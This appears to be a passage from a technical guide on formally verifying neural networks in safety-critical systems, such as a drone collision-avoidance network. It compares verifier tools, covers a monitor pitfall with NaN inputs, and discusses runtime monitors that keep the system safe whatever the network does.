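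The C code uses 32-bit numbers and adds from left to right, and the engineers disable compiler options that could reorder additions. The code also scales the inputs before running the network. If it converts a distance d into (d − 20,000) / 60,000, then the range 1,000 to 3,000 metres becomes −0.3167 to −0.2833, with both limits rounded outward. If an engineer entered the unscaled distances in the property file, the proof would cover inputs that the network never receives.

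**The tool families.** Each part needs a different kind of tool:

| Part | What to prove | Tool family |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The turn properties | Neural-network verifier |
| C inference code | No access outside an array, no integer overflow | Model checker for C, such as CBMC |
| Monitor | The backup takes over within two cycles of an invalid input | Model checker with k-induction, such as ESBMC |
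| Safety argument | The proved claims and stated assumptions support the conclusion | Human review |

Model checkers did poorly on whole networks in the tests by Manino and colleagues, but here the C code only needs a proof of memory safety. Its loops have fixed lengths, so CBMC's unwinding assertions should pass. Array indices don't depend on the weights, so the floating-point multiplications, which are hard to verify, don't affect memory safety.

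The monitor connects the proofs, because the network's property holds only for inputs in the verified region. The team proves further properties for other regions, and the monitor calls the backup whenever an input lies outside all of them. This check has a trap. A faulty sensor may produce NaN ("not a number"), a floating-point value for which comparisons such as < and > are always false. For a single region, the first line below lets NaN through, while the second calls the backup:

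```
if (d < 1000 || d > 3000) use_backup();
if (!(d >= 1000 && d <= 3000)) use_backup();
```

A model checker that considers every possible value of d would find this error.

**The network verifier.** α,β-CROWN and Marabou are both realistic candidates:

| Criterion | α,β-CROWN | Marabou with proof output |
|---|---|---|
| Record on ACAS Xu | All 186 tasks in 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds each | 151 of 180 queries in the tests by Isac and colleagues |
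| Hidden counterexamples | Bugs found by the first SoundnessBench; one wrong answer in 2026 | Bugs found by the first SoundnessBench; did not compete in 2026 |
| Checkable "unsat" | No proof output in the description of its 2026 entry | Proof trees; the verified checker did not yet support lemmas in November 2025 |
| Trusted base | The verifier, PyTorch and CUDA, sometimes Gurobi | The checker, and the translation of the network file into equations |
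| Rounding on the drone | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hardware and licences | Best with a GPU; Gurobi for some tasks | CPU; no extra licence |

The two tools' results on ACAS Xu aren't directly comparable because they come from tests of different properties on different computers. This network is small enough for the team to use both tools. α,β-CROWN gives quick answers while the engineers are still changing the network, and Marabou produces the proofs for the release.

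If Marabou can't finish verifying a property, the team can split the distance range into ten 200-metre strips and verify each one separately. A reviewer must then confirm that the strips leave no gaps. If a strip still has no proof, the team can have the monitor call the backup whenever the distance falls in that strip. The team can instead rely on agreement between α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, and state in the safety argument that no checkable proof exists.

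**What stays unproved.** Even if every tool succeeds, the safety argument has to support these claims in other ways:

- The two properties express what collision avoidance requires.
- Marabou's equations match the network file, and the weights in the C code match both.
- Rounding changes each score by less than 0.0005. Each neuron adds about 50 products, and its own worst-case error is roughly three millionths of their combined size, but later layers can amplify it.
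- The sensors measure distance, angles and speeds accurately enough.
- The advised turn really avoids the other aircraft. This depends on the drone's movement and on what the other pilot does.
- The backup is safe.
- The compiler and processor work correctly, and the code finishes within each cycle.

Testing can support several of these claims. The engineers can run the C code and ONNX Runtime on millions of inputs and compare the scores, which would quickly expose a wrong weight or a scaling error. Combining verification with methods such as testing is normal practice, and 13 of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees recommended it or reported doing it.

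### Weighing the trade-offs

**A fast verifier or one with proofs.** At the average speed that Isac and colleagues measured on ACAS Xu, Marabou could settle forty queries, with minimised and checked proofs, in under three and a half hours. That delay matters little for a network released twice a year, but it is inconvenient for engineers who retrain the network several times a day. A hard property can take far longer. A team should choose a verifier with proofs if its network is small enough for one to handle, and otherwise use a fast verifier with more testing and an independent check. Ladner and colleagues cite work by NeuralSAT's developers on generating and checking proofs, so the trade-off between speed and proofs may shrink.

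A team can guard against verifier errors by using a verifier that produces certificates for a separate checker, or by running a second verifier. The checker protects against errors in the search, but not against a misread network file if the checker takes its equations from the verifier. A second verifier with its own code for reading the file might catch that error. If the budget allows only one of these protections, a certificate is usually better, because two verifiers may share formulas or libraries to an extent nobody can measure. The team can then separately test whether the file was read correctly by comparing the equations with the network's output on sample inputs.

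Requiring two tools to agree also reduces coverage, because a team can then count only the tasks that both solve. For α,β-CROWN and PyRAT on the CIFAR-100 photographs, that is at most 119 of 200 tasks, the number PyRAT solved. König found that verifiers solve different tasks, so a team that accepts a proof from either tool can cover more tasks than it could with one.

A commercial vendor's qualification kit can save the team months of writing documents and tests, and a support contract makes the vendor responsible for fixing bugs. But the team usually can't inspect the code and depends on the vendor's prices and plans. With an open tool, the team can read the code, fix it and keep it for decades, but has to pay for the qualification work itself. For the C code and the monitor, a commercial tool is often the better choice if its qualified features cover what the team needs. For the network,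 there is hardly any choice yet, and an open verifier with a small separate checker is the most promising option.

### When the network is too large to verify

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller network. Engineers can train one to imitate the large network, verify it and install it in the product. They can't install the large network instead, because the proof doesn't apply to it. They can also retrain the network with verification in mind, which greatly helped CORA on the robot-navigation problem. Shrinking the input region until the verifier succeeds is more dangerous, because the proof may then cover almost none of the situations that arise when the product is used. A team that does this should state in its safety argument what share of the intended region the proof covers.

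Another option is to put a small verified network in front of the large one as a filter. One set of tasks in VNN-COMP has networks with 128 hidden neurons that could screen questions to a chatbot, for example to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. The proofs cover regions of numbers that represent a sentence and its paraphrases, but they don't cover Sentence-BERT, the much larger network that produces those numbers. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the verified region.

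The strongest approach is to design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on the network. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, can brake at 6 metres per second squared and checks its distance from the obstacle every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the network accelerates at 3 metres per second squared until the next check. The car then travels about 2 metres, reaches 20.3 metres per second and needs another 34.3 metres to stop. If a monitor brakes fully whenever the distance is below 36.4 metres at this speed, and calculates the threshold the same way at other speeds, the car stops in time whatever the network does. Engineers can prove this with ordinary tools because the network's output appears in the proof only as an arbitrary command.

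The proof assumes that the brakes are dry and respond at once, and that the measured distance is correct. If the distance comes from the same camera network that nobody could verify, the monitor needs a separate sensor, such as radar. The car will also brake in some situations that a good network would have handled smoothly, and wider safety margins make this happen more often.

Some tasks have no safe backup. No simple rule can replace a network that detects tumours in scans, and nobody can write a formula for "tumour" to verify the network against. Developers of such a system have to rely on tests, statistical guarantees and human review, and they shouldn't describe the network as verified in its safety argument.
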